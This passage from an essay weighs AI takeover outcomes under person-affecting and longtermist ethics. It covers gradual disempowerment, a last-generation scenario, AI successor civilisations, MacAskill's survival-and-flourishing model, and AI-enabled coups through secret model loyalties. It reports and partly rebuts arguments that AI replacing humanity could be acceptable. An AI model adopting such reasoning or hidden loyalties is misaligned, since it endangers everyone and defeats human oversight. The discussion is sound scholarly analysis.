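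They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The first could turn into the second. In a hypothetical example, if the economy grows tenfold while the share of it that serves people falls to a fifth, people have twice as much as they do today. If the economy then reaches a hundred times its present size but their share falls to 1 per cent, they are back where they started. When their share falls faster than the economy grows, they get poorer, and by then they may have no power to stop it.

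Someone who counts only present people's comfort would not call the prosperous stage a catastrophe, and might call it the best time anyone has lived through. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people can no longer direct resources towards the future they want. The two views differ less if poverty follows, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction. But if people only begin to go hungry in 2100, most of those alive today will have died before it could affect them.

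The argument probably underestimates how long institutions can last after the conditions that produced them have gone. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, partly because it was one before it found any. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so the example doesn't test what would happen if a state needed none of these things. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in gradual scenarios, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. If social disruption slowed AI development, people would have more time to react. Competition between companies and countries makes a long interruption unlikely, but the assumption still needs defending.

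Someone who wants to prevent gradual disempowerment has to protect human influence even where it is inefficient, for example by limiting how much of the economy AI systems can control. People alive today would then miss out on some economic growth. Two people who support the same research on preventing a violent takeover could easily disagree about such a limit if one of them cares only about people now alive.

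### The comfortable last generation

Suppose AI takes control, cures the diseases of everyone alive and gives each of them 1,400 years of comfortable life, the lifespan in Bostrom's timing models. But nobody else is ever born, and when the last person dies, nothing of value remains.

This case is hard to classify. In his earlier estimates, Greenblatt didn't count an AI as killing people if it let them live out a normal lifespan and then allowed human civilisation to end. His later notes for Redwood Research count a takeover as extinction if it leads to everyone's death within 300 years. If the last generation lived for 1,400 years, that definition wouldn't cover the case either.

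On a view that counts only present people's years of life, the last generation's outcome is far better than a world in which humanity never builds superintelligence and carries on as before. Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left have 320 billion years between them. With 1,400 years each, they have about 11 trillion, or 35 times as many.

On the impersonal view, a takeover that spares present people but prevents future people from existing is nearly as bad as killing everybody tomorrow. If the 100 trillion future people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate would each live for 70 years, the world loses 7,000 trillion years of life. The years that present people gain by being spared are less than 0.17 per cent of that.

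Anyone who gives future people even a little weight will probably side with the longtermist. If the AI extends people's lives by 1,360 years, the loss outweighs the gain when a year of a future person's life counts for more than about one 640th of a year of a present person's. If it extends them by only 20 years, a weight of one 44,000th is enough. For someone who cares about the next generation as much as their own but about nobody after that, the answer depends on how many years the AI adds. A next generation of eight billion would have about 560 billion years of life, which is more than today's people would gain from an extra 20 years each but far less than they would gain from an extra 1,360.

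These sums leave out much of what present people care about. Many want children, and an AI that made them infertile would harm them whether or not the unborn have claims. A person-affecting view can include this harm if it counts what people want as well as how pleasant their lives are. The harm is harder to identify if people stop wanting children, perhaps because they prefer the AI companions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to become common. Nobody would then feel deprived, and whether anyone had been wronged would depend on whether the AI had manipulated them.

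Another objection is that people lose self-government. People who can't change how they are ruled depend on their ruler's goodwill, and many philosophers consider that dependence a loss of freedom even when the ruler is generous. Kulveit and colleagues compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. If this freedom is part of a good life, the last generation has lost something, even if most of them never notice.

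People also take part in projects they expect others to continue. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that humanity has become infertile, though everyone already alive will live out a normal life. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now do, including cancer research and other work whose benefits lie mostly in the future. A life of 1,400 years would weaken this effect, since the researchers might live to see the cure. The effect would weaken less for someone who wants to hand down a language or a religion, because there would be no one to receive it.

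All three objections concern harm to people now alive, so someone who thinks the unborn have no claims on us can still raise them. Unlike the harm in the longtermist's objection, this harm is limited, because it cannot grow with the number of people who might have lived. A 30-year-old who badly wants a family might still choose 1,400 years of good health without one. Another might refuse, and we can't show that either is mistaken with a calculation that includes only years of life.

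### Caring less about the future, and not caring at all

A critic challenged Bostrom on this point in a discussion of his timing paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He objected to equating existing people's interests with their own wellbeing, since they also care about humanity's future. He was confident that almost any politician would say it would be a catastrophe for everyone in the world to become infertile, even if they otherwise lived happily until they died.

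Bostrom answered that governments don't follow any moral theory consistently, but that "benefit currently existing citizens" describes their behaviour better than "benefit all possible future people equally". They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for living people, and they often leave their successors with large debts. The critic agreed that hardly anybody cares about future people as much as present people, and said that he probably didn't either. But he said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive lives out their life happily.

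Bostrom replied that his earlier papers had used an impersonal view, which is even further from how governments decide, and asked whether the critic thought those papers deserved the same condemnation. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't answer the objection. The example of the comfortable last generation shows that ignoring the future and giving it a little weight can lead to opposite verdicts, so it matters which approach better describes what people want.

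Another participant doubted that people care much about humanity's future, citing falling birth rates and the survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, in which respondents didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But a couple who want only one child needn't be happy for everyone else to have none, and the same respondents said that humanity should prevent its own extinction. People would have to have no concern for the future to see nothing wrong with the last generation, and the evidence shows only that most people's concern is limited.

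### If a machine civilisation takes our place

In the opposite case, AI kills everyone and then builds its own civilisation, with art, friendship and trillions of conscious beings who enjoy their lives. For someone who counts only people now alive, this is exactly as bad as a dead planet. On a fully impersonal view, which counts lives regardless of who has them, the new civilisation could make up for most or all of the loss. Longtermists who include conscious machines in their larger estimates of the future population have already accepted that such lives can count.

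Christiano has summarised the case for AI successors with some sympathy. We would rather the future followed our values than an AI's, but earlier generations would have disliked many of our values, and we benefit because they didn't get to make theirs permanent. If our positions were reversed, we wouldn't want our makers to keep us as slaves just to ensure that their values won. He thinks the usual example of an AI that fills the universe with paperclips makes an AI's goals seem sillier and emptier than they are likely to be.

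Matthew Barnett, who rejects longtermism, has argued from utilitarian premises that utilitarians have little reason to prefer a human future to one run by AI. In his view, most people aren't utilitarians and would use their share of the universe for themselves and their families. AI systems, he adds, learn from human writing and may well be conscious if they are complex enough to run a civilisation.

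Grace's argument about values supports the same conclusion. People disagree even after long reflection, so human values span a range, and the values of an AI that had learned from us might fall within it. A future run by such an AI would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other person. The usual reply is that values are fragile: a future could be worthless if the AI's values lacked just one ingredient, such as a dislike of boredom. Grace compares this to drawing a face and forgetting the nose, which a child working from memory might do but AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever do.

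These arguments give much stronger support to the claim that AI could have values like ours than to the claim that an AI that had killed us all would have them. If Christiano is right that sparing us would take a billionth of the available resources, an AI that kills everyone merely to expand faster cares less about other beings than almost any human does, and we should expect less from the civilisation it builds. This inference is weaker if people die in a war between AI systems, since an otherwise decent AI might kill to avoid losing to a worse one.

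The successors might also have no experiences. They could build cities and write symphonies that nobody would enjoy, and a total utilitarian would see no value in the result. No one has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. Even if the successors are conscious, their lives might be bad, or consist of a single pleasant moment repeated forever.

A longtermist can combine these doubts. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the successors are conscious, and that if they are, their civilisation is worth a fifth as much as ours would have been. Its expected value is then 10 per cent of what extinction destroys, so the case for preventing extinction is almost as strong as before. Even if it replaced 90 per cent, the remaining loss would equal 10 trillion human lives on the restricted estimate. On Lifland's figures, AI safety would then cost about 30 cents per life saved instead of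 3, still far less than malaria nets. But if longtermists came to expect a machine civilisation to be better than a human one, then by the same calculation they should welcome the takeover.

An animal advocate has argued that our defeat by AI would quite likely be an improvement, since people confine and kill billions of other animals. A commenter asked why the same reasoning wouldn't support releasing a deadly virus in every city. The advocate replied that he wanted only to reduce suffering and had never proposed killing anyone. The question is still a good one, because if all that matters is the amount of suffering afterwards, it makes no difference whether an AI or a virus removes the people.

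Most people would answer that killing everybody is wrong whatever comes next. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Clippy, the imaginary AI that makes paperclips, has two faults: it values paperclips too much, and it is willing to kill people and take what belongs to them. Someone who loved paperclips but respected other people's lives and property would merely be eccentric. A utilitarian who would kill everyone to fill the universe with happy minds has a better goal than Clippy but is just as willing to kill for it.

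Longtermists can accept this, because believing an outcome is best doesn't commit them to pursuing it by any means. A developer who expected a splendid machine civilisation would still have no right to risk eight billion lives to create it. Longtermists and people who care only about the living can agree again here, though now because of a rule against killing rather than the size of the loss. That rule doesn't help if gradual disempowerment leads to a shrinking human population and a thriving AI civilisation without anyone being killed or deceived. A longtermist then has to decide how much the machines' lives are worth.

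The table compares each outcome with a world in which AI never takes over and human lifespans don't increase. "Worthless" means that whatever the machines do after taking over has no value.

| Outcome | Counting only present people's years and comfort | Impersonal view | If present people's freedom, wish for children and shared projects also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and the AI future is worthless | Total loss | Almost total loss | Total loss |
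| Everyone dies, and a flourishing AI civilisation follows | Total loss | Anything from a large loss to a gain, depending on the machines' lives | Total loss, unless people would have seen the machines as their heirs |
| Half of humanity dies, the survivors live comfortably under AI, and the rest of the future is worthless | About half lost, or a gain if the survivors live for centuries | Almost total loss | Worse than the deaths alone, because the survivors have lost control |
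| Everyone lives for 1,400 comfortable years, no one is born again, and the AI future is worthless | Enormous gain | Almost total loss | Disputed: much longer lives, but without children, heirs or self-government |
| People grow richer but permanently lose control, and the AI future is worthless | Gain | Very large loss | Disputed: more comfort, less freedom |
| People lose control and later can't afford necessities | Large loss if it happens within their lifetimes, otherwise little or none | Very large loss, unless the machines' lives are valuable | Loss from the time people lose control |

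## Futures that suit people now alive and fail those who come later

Humanity could keep control of AI and still have a poor long-run future. Suppose AI systems do what the people in charge of them want, and by 2060 almost everyone on Earth is healthy and rich. For someone who counts only people now alive, that is a success. A longtermist would also want to know what people do with their new powers, because they might make irreversible decisions.

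### What could go wrong in a prosperous world

People might lock in their values or institutions before they have had time to find the mistakes in them. In the past, bad regimes often ended because the ruler died, the soldiers changed sides or a foreign army arrived. But machine soldiers might never change sides, medicine might keep a ruler alive for centuries, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Even well-meant values could do harm if they were locked in. If well-meaning legislators in 1800 could have written laws for machines to enforce forever, few women would have the vote today. People who lock in their own values are unlikely to notice what is wrong with those values, so the generation that makes the mistake may live happily with it.

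The first people to claim resources in space could also decide the future for everyone else. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a company that captured much of the rest might take nothing that anyone now uses. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory beyond the Earth, but lawyers disagree about whether private companies may own what they extract there. If self-copying machines could settle other star systems and their owners could easily defend them, whoever sent the first machines might end up with most of the reachable universe. Those owners could make everyone now alive rich and still waste nearly all of the resources they had claimed.

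Most beings who ever live might be digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. If they are, people could make trillions of them cheaply and might treat them as equipment.

An s-risk is a risk of astronomical amounts of suffering, which could come from mistreated digital minds or from a cruel regime that nobody can remove. A commenter under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* gave the example of people spreading wild animals to other planets, where many would starve or be eaten. The commenter pointed out that this isn't bad for any human or animal alive now, so someone who counts only existing beings has no reason to object.

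### Survival multiplied by value

In 2022, MacAskill warned Alexander about locking in poor values. Three years later, he wrote a series of essays for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, on how to improve the long-run future. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates two ways of doing this. People can work on *surviving*, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, or on *flourishing*, which means making the future better if we do avoid them.

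Let *S* be the chance of survival, and let *F* be the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *F*. MacAskill illustrates this with figures close to his own view: if *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, the expected value is 0.08.

- If we removed all the risk of catastrophe, the value would be 1 × 0.1, or 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
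- If we removed the whole shortfall in value, it would be 0.8 × 1, or 0.80, a gain of 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

The next table shows how the ratio depends on the two inputs. The first two rows use MacAskill's numbers, and the others use less favourable ones.

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from removing the whole shortfall | Ratio |
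|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The shortfall is the bigger problem whenever *F* is lower than *S*. MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. If the worlds that safety work saves would achieve only 5 per cent of the value of the best future, removing the risk gains 0.01 instead of 0.02, and the ratio doubles to 72.

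In the timing models, the longtermist was more cautious about risking extinction, but this calculation can make the longtermist less cautious. For example, a policy might raise the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best but lower the chance of survival from 80 to 64 per cent. The expected value would stay at 8 per cent of the best, so a longtermist who went only by the formula would be indifferent. People now alive would face a 16-point increase in the chance of a catastrophe that could kill them. MacAskill doesn't propose such a trade. He says nobody has to maximise the good by every available means, and that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival.

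He also thinks the rest of the world neglects flourishing more than survival, since self-interest already gives people a reason to avoid catastrophe. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that shared fear of AI will keep the two camps together. If AI safety appeals to everybody, longtermists can expect other people to pay for it, so they have a reason to spend their own money on things that only longtermists want.

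### What the 2025 debate asked

EA Forum users debated the same choice a few months before the essays came out. During EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), from 17 to 23 March, they voted on whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) explained that "on the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder would do the most good.

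People voted on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Those who explained their votes were spread widely along it, with several near the middle. The votes are hard to interpret because "our" extinction meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds. A future in which AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation therefore counted as survival.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but under this definition he voted against giving priority to extinction because he expected intelligent life to continue after most AI catastrophes. Another voter found the definition so far from ordinary usage that he ignored it, and he agreed fairly strongly that extinction should have priority. Two people who wanted more AI safety work could vote on opposite sides, so the vote is a poor measure of support for AI safety.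 Tremlett suggested changing the definition so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt replied that people would then have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on what they were voting about.

Extinction was also much less likely under this definition. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, put the chance of it this century at far below 1 per cent. Matthew Barnett, who wants AI sooner for the sake of living people, called it extremely unlikely over the next several decades and thought it more useful to ensure a good transition to artificial life.

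jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected to holding the debate at all. Most work on existential risk both lowers the chance of extinction and improves the futures in which we survive, and arguing in public about which matters more could alienate possible allies. This is a good reason not to put the question to voters or ministers. But a foundation choosing between research on AI control and research on the rights of digital minds can't avoid it.

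### Are very good futures rare?

MacAskill's ratio of 36 depends heavily on his estimate that a surviving civilisation would reach only a tenth of the best feasible value. In MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), he and Moorhouse defend this estimate partly by treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that one serious mistake can remove most of it. Suppose five things matter: how many beings live, how well they live, how they treat digital minds, how they use space, and how free they are to correct their mistakes. If a civilisation scores 60 per cent on each, multiplying the scores gives 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 per cent. If the scores should be averaged instead, the result is 60 per cent.

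Multiplication is clearly right for some of these, since ten times as many people living half as well gives five times the total wellbeing. It is less obviously right for others, since a society that makes beautiful art and uses a quarter of the available stars hasn't lost three-quarters of the value of its art.

The estimate also depends on how value grows as a civilisation gets larger. Under total utilitarianism, a civilisation with a billionth of the happy people it could support achieves a billionth of the possible value. On another view, extra happy lives add less and less value once there are already a great many. If the first trillion happy lives had 90 per cent of the value that any number could have, a civilisation that never left the solar system could achieve 90 per cent of the possible value. The table's last two rows would then be closer to the truth than the first two, and avoiding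 extinction would matter at least as much as improving what follows.

The shortfall is mostly irrelevant to people now alive, whichever method is right. MacAskill imagines a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we currently want. He thinks this might be only a slight improvement on today's world, relative to how good the best feasible future would be. But for someone who counts only the living, that slight improvement would include nearly all the gains they care about.

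Future people, with more time and better advice, might do far better than a common-sense utopia without help from anyone alive today. One voter in Tremlett's thread said that if we avoid extinction, plenty of people will have time to look after the future. Another thought that abundance would make conflicts between values easy to resolve. If the universe has room for several kinds of society, each group could largely have what it wants. MacAskill is less hopeful and doesn't expect future people to converge on the best use of their resources. They may want different things because their values differ, and more information won't change that.

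### Do early choices last?

Even a great improvement in society does little for the long-run future if its effects soon fade. If an improvement lost 1 per cent of its remaining effect each year, about 37 per cent would be left after a century and 0.004 per cent after a thousand years. Its total benefit over all time would equal only 100 years of the original improvement. Extinction is permanent, which is why several voters thought that preventing it was almost the only reliable way to affect the far future. One asked for an example of work done 20 years ago that was meant to improve the long-run future and still had meaningful effects.

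History is an imperfect guide to how long institutions will last, because advanced AI could make them last much longer. An AI system can run a government without dying, and its operators can check later versions against saved copies of the original. An agreement on who owns other star systems may be impossible to reverse once the machines have left for them. MacAskill therefore argues that people can have a lasting effect on the future in ways other than preventing catastrophe.

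One voter thought that we should deal with dangerous technology first and improve values later, because a technology is most likely to cause extinction soon after its invention. But he acknowledged that the early years of superintelligence may be just as decisive for which values prevail. If so, people can't safely put off improving values until the danger of extinction has passed.

Making an improvement last means making it hard to reverse, which is also what makes lock-in dangerous. MacAskill's answer is to aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes its big decisions after careful thought. People would try to protect later generations' ability to choose without deciding for them what a good society looks like. This is sensible, but it still requires some lock-in. A rule that keeps options open must be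 hard to abolish, so somebody has to decide now which changes later people will be allowed to make.

### Can anyone predict the effects?

MacAskill thinks tractability is the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that flourishing is in the same range of importance as survival. It was also the most common objection in the debate, where at least a dozen voters said they favoured work on extinction because they doubted anyone could do much to improve the futures in which we survive. One voter thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another was optimistic about the very best research of this kind, but expected most of the work people actually did to be confused or doomed.

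On MacAskill's numbers, work on flourishing can be 36 times less tractable than work on survival and still do as much good. Lifland assumed that $3 billion could remove 1 per cent of the risk from AI. If it removed 1 per cent of all the risk in MacAskill's example, spending the same money on flourishing would do as much good by raising *F* from 10 per cent to 10.025 per cent. No one could tell whether they had raised *F* by that much or lowered it by the same amount, though the target seems very modest. Safety researchers can't measure the chance of catastrophe either, but they can at least test whether a method catches an AI system that is lying.

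Tremlett was also uncomfortable about shaping the future beyond preventing extinction, because visions of the future that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. He argued that preventing extinction is right on most moral views. Another voter worried about fights over shares of the universe, because if utilitarians capture another 5 per cent for their aims, everybody else gets 5 per cent less. Such fights are also bad for living people, who would be caught up in them long before anybody reached another galaxy.

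The expected value of survival is lower if futures can have negative value. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of reaching 10 per cent of the value of the best future and a 10 per cent chance of producing suffering as bad as the best future is good. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1, or −0.01, so raising the chance of survival would slightly lower the expected value of the future. Several voters thought the future was more likely to be bad than good, often because of how people treat farm animals.

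The 2025 preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* considers what follows if we have no idea whether the long-run future is good or bad. On a strong version of this ignorance, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. The far future then gives us no reason to prevent extinction, so most of the reason has to come from the lives of people now alive. A longtermist this uncertain should therefore compare AI safety with malaria nets much as a donor who counts only the living would.

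### Seizures of power

One way the long-run future could go wrong is also a serious threat to people alive now. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Soldiers and officials might refuse to take part in a coup, but a head of government could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company might build a secret loyalty into its models, which would remain after the army and the civil service bought them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack, plan and persuade better than everyone else.

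A coup like this could happen within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and that living under the new regime would make the rest of each person's life a quarter less valuable. For eight billion people, the expected loss is 8 billion × 0.05 × 0.25, which is equivalent to 100 million deaths or a 1.25 per cent chance of extinction. The 5 per cent and the quarter are invented, but someone who counts only people now alive would have to think them far too high to dismiss the danger.

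The remedies also suit both groups. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to inspect models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems so that no single group has all of them. MacAskill considers reducing the concentration of power a promising way to improve the long-run future. A citizen who wants to keep the right to vote could support the same laws as a longtermist.

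The agreement is weaker when the people with power treat everyone well. Imagine that an alliance of democracies uses its lead in AI to end war, guarantees a good income to everyone alive, and writes a permanent constitution that its AI systems enforce. Many people would gladly accept this, particularly those living under dictatorships. A longtermist might oppose it because no one could later correct the constitution. The case for keeping it would weaken as the memory of war faded, while the harm from its mistakes would continue to grow.

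### Minds that nobody has made yet

The treatment of digital minds divides the two groups more sharply. On the person-affecting view, the mistreatment of a trillion digital minds in 2090 doesn't count against anything we do now, because none of them exists yet. If some AI systems are already conscious, they would count as present beings, but the view would still exclude the much larger number that people may create later.

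Most people who say they are neutral about making happy people don't accept this. They think it is wrong to create someone who will live in agony, but that nobody has a duty to create someone who will be happy. One voter in Tremlett's thread defended this asymmetry. Another saw no value in ensuring that future beings exist for their own sake, but still put their welfare first. He argued that extinction would harm billions of people, while a future without extinction could contain an astronomical number of beings whose lives go well or badly. So a person can reject the usual longtermist reason for preventing extinction and still care more about the far future than about the risk to people now alive.

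Whether digital minds would suffer is very uncertain. One voter compared them with factory-farmed animals and slaves, whose owners cause suffering mostly as a by-product of using them. Someone replied that animals and slaves suffer partly because they are badly suited to what their owners want, whereas engineers could design digital workers to enjoy their work. Engineers would also have a commercial reason to do so, the reply argued, because workers who need coercion are less efficient. The first voter answered that we don't understand consciousness well enough to know whether such a design had worked, and that a machine's productivity may depend on its computing power and data rather than on whether it enjoys the work.

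The reply is convincing. A company can measure output but not happiness, so competition will remove suffering only where suffering lowers output. The decision also falls to present people, who may have an interest in not finding out whether their machines can suffer, because they would lose some of the benefit if conscious AI systems could refuse work or demand payment. A year later, Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, announced a forum debate on a similar question, whether a world where AI goes well for humans would by default go well for other sentient beings too.

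A government could prepare without settling any of this, for example by funding research on machine consciousness or banning the deliberate creation of systems that suffer. Voters might well support such a ban if they gave up little for it. Their support would be less certain if protecting digital minds delayed cures or cheap services.

### Would people who live for centuries protect the future?

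If AI ends ageing, people now alive might have a selfish reason to care about the far future, because they would live in it. A 30-year-old who expects to be alive in the year 3000 has good reason to worry about who controls space and whether future governments will be decent. Concern for present and for future people would then largely be concern for the same people.

This argument works best for dangers that would affect everybody. Someone with centuries left to live has more to lose from a war in 2200 or a regime that nobody can remove, and might support safeguards that do nothing for them before 2100. But the people it covers would still die eventually. In Bostrom's models, about 0.07 per cent of them die each year after a successful launch. Of eight billion people, about half would be alive after 1,000 years, some 7 million after 10,000 years, and perhaps half a dozen after 30,000, while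 a longtermist may be thinking about billions of years. The death rate could fall much further, for instance if people could keep backup copies of their minds, but even people who never died would have reasons to neglect others.

People now alive would mainly want the future to go well for themselves. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an equal division would give each of them about twelve. One star would be more than enough for a life of great luxury. On Bostrom's figure of 10 billion people per star, the other eleven could support 110 billion people, but the owner would decide whether those people ever lived and on what terms, and would lose nothing by leaving the stars empty.

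Newcomers could also threaten what the first generation has. If everyone had one vote, people now alive would lose their majority once more than eight billion others had been born. With digital minds this could happen in an afternoon, since someone could copy a loyal mind ten billion times before an election. The first generation could understandably refuse the copies a vote, but the same rule would leave ten billion different minds without any say in how others treat them. Longer lives would give the first generation more time to defend its own interests, which could still differ from the newcomers'.

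Ending death from old age might also slow moral progress. Public attitudes change partly because people change their minds and partly because older generations die and younger ones with different views replace them. The second process would almost stop, and the people with the most property and experience would be those who grew up with the moral views of the early 21st century. They might be wise enough to reconsider those views over the centuries. If they weren't, newcomers would have to wait much longer than any previous generation for a chance to change those views.
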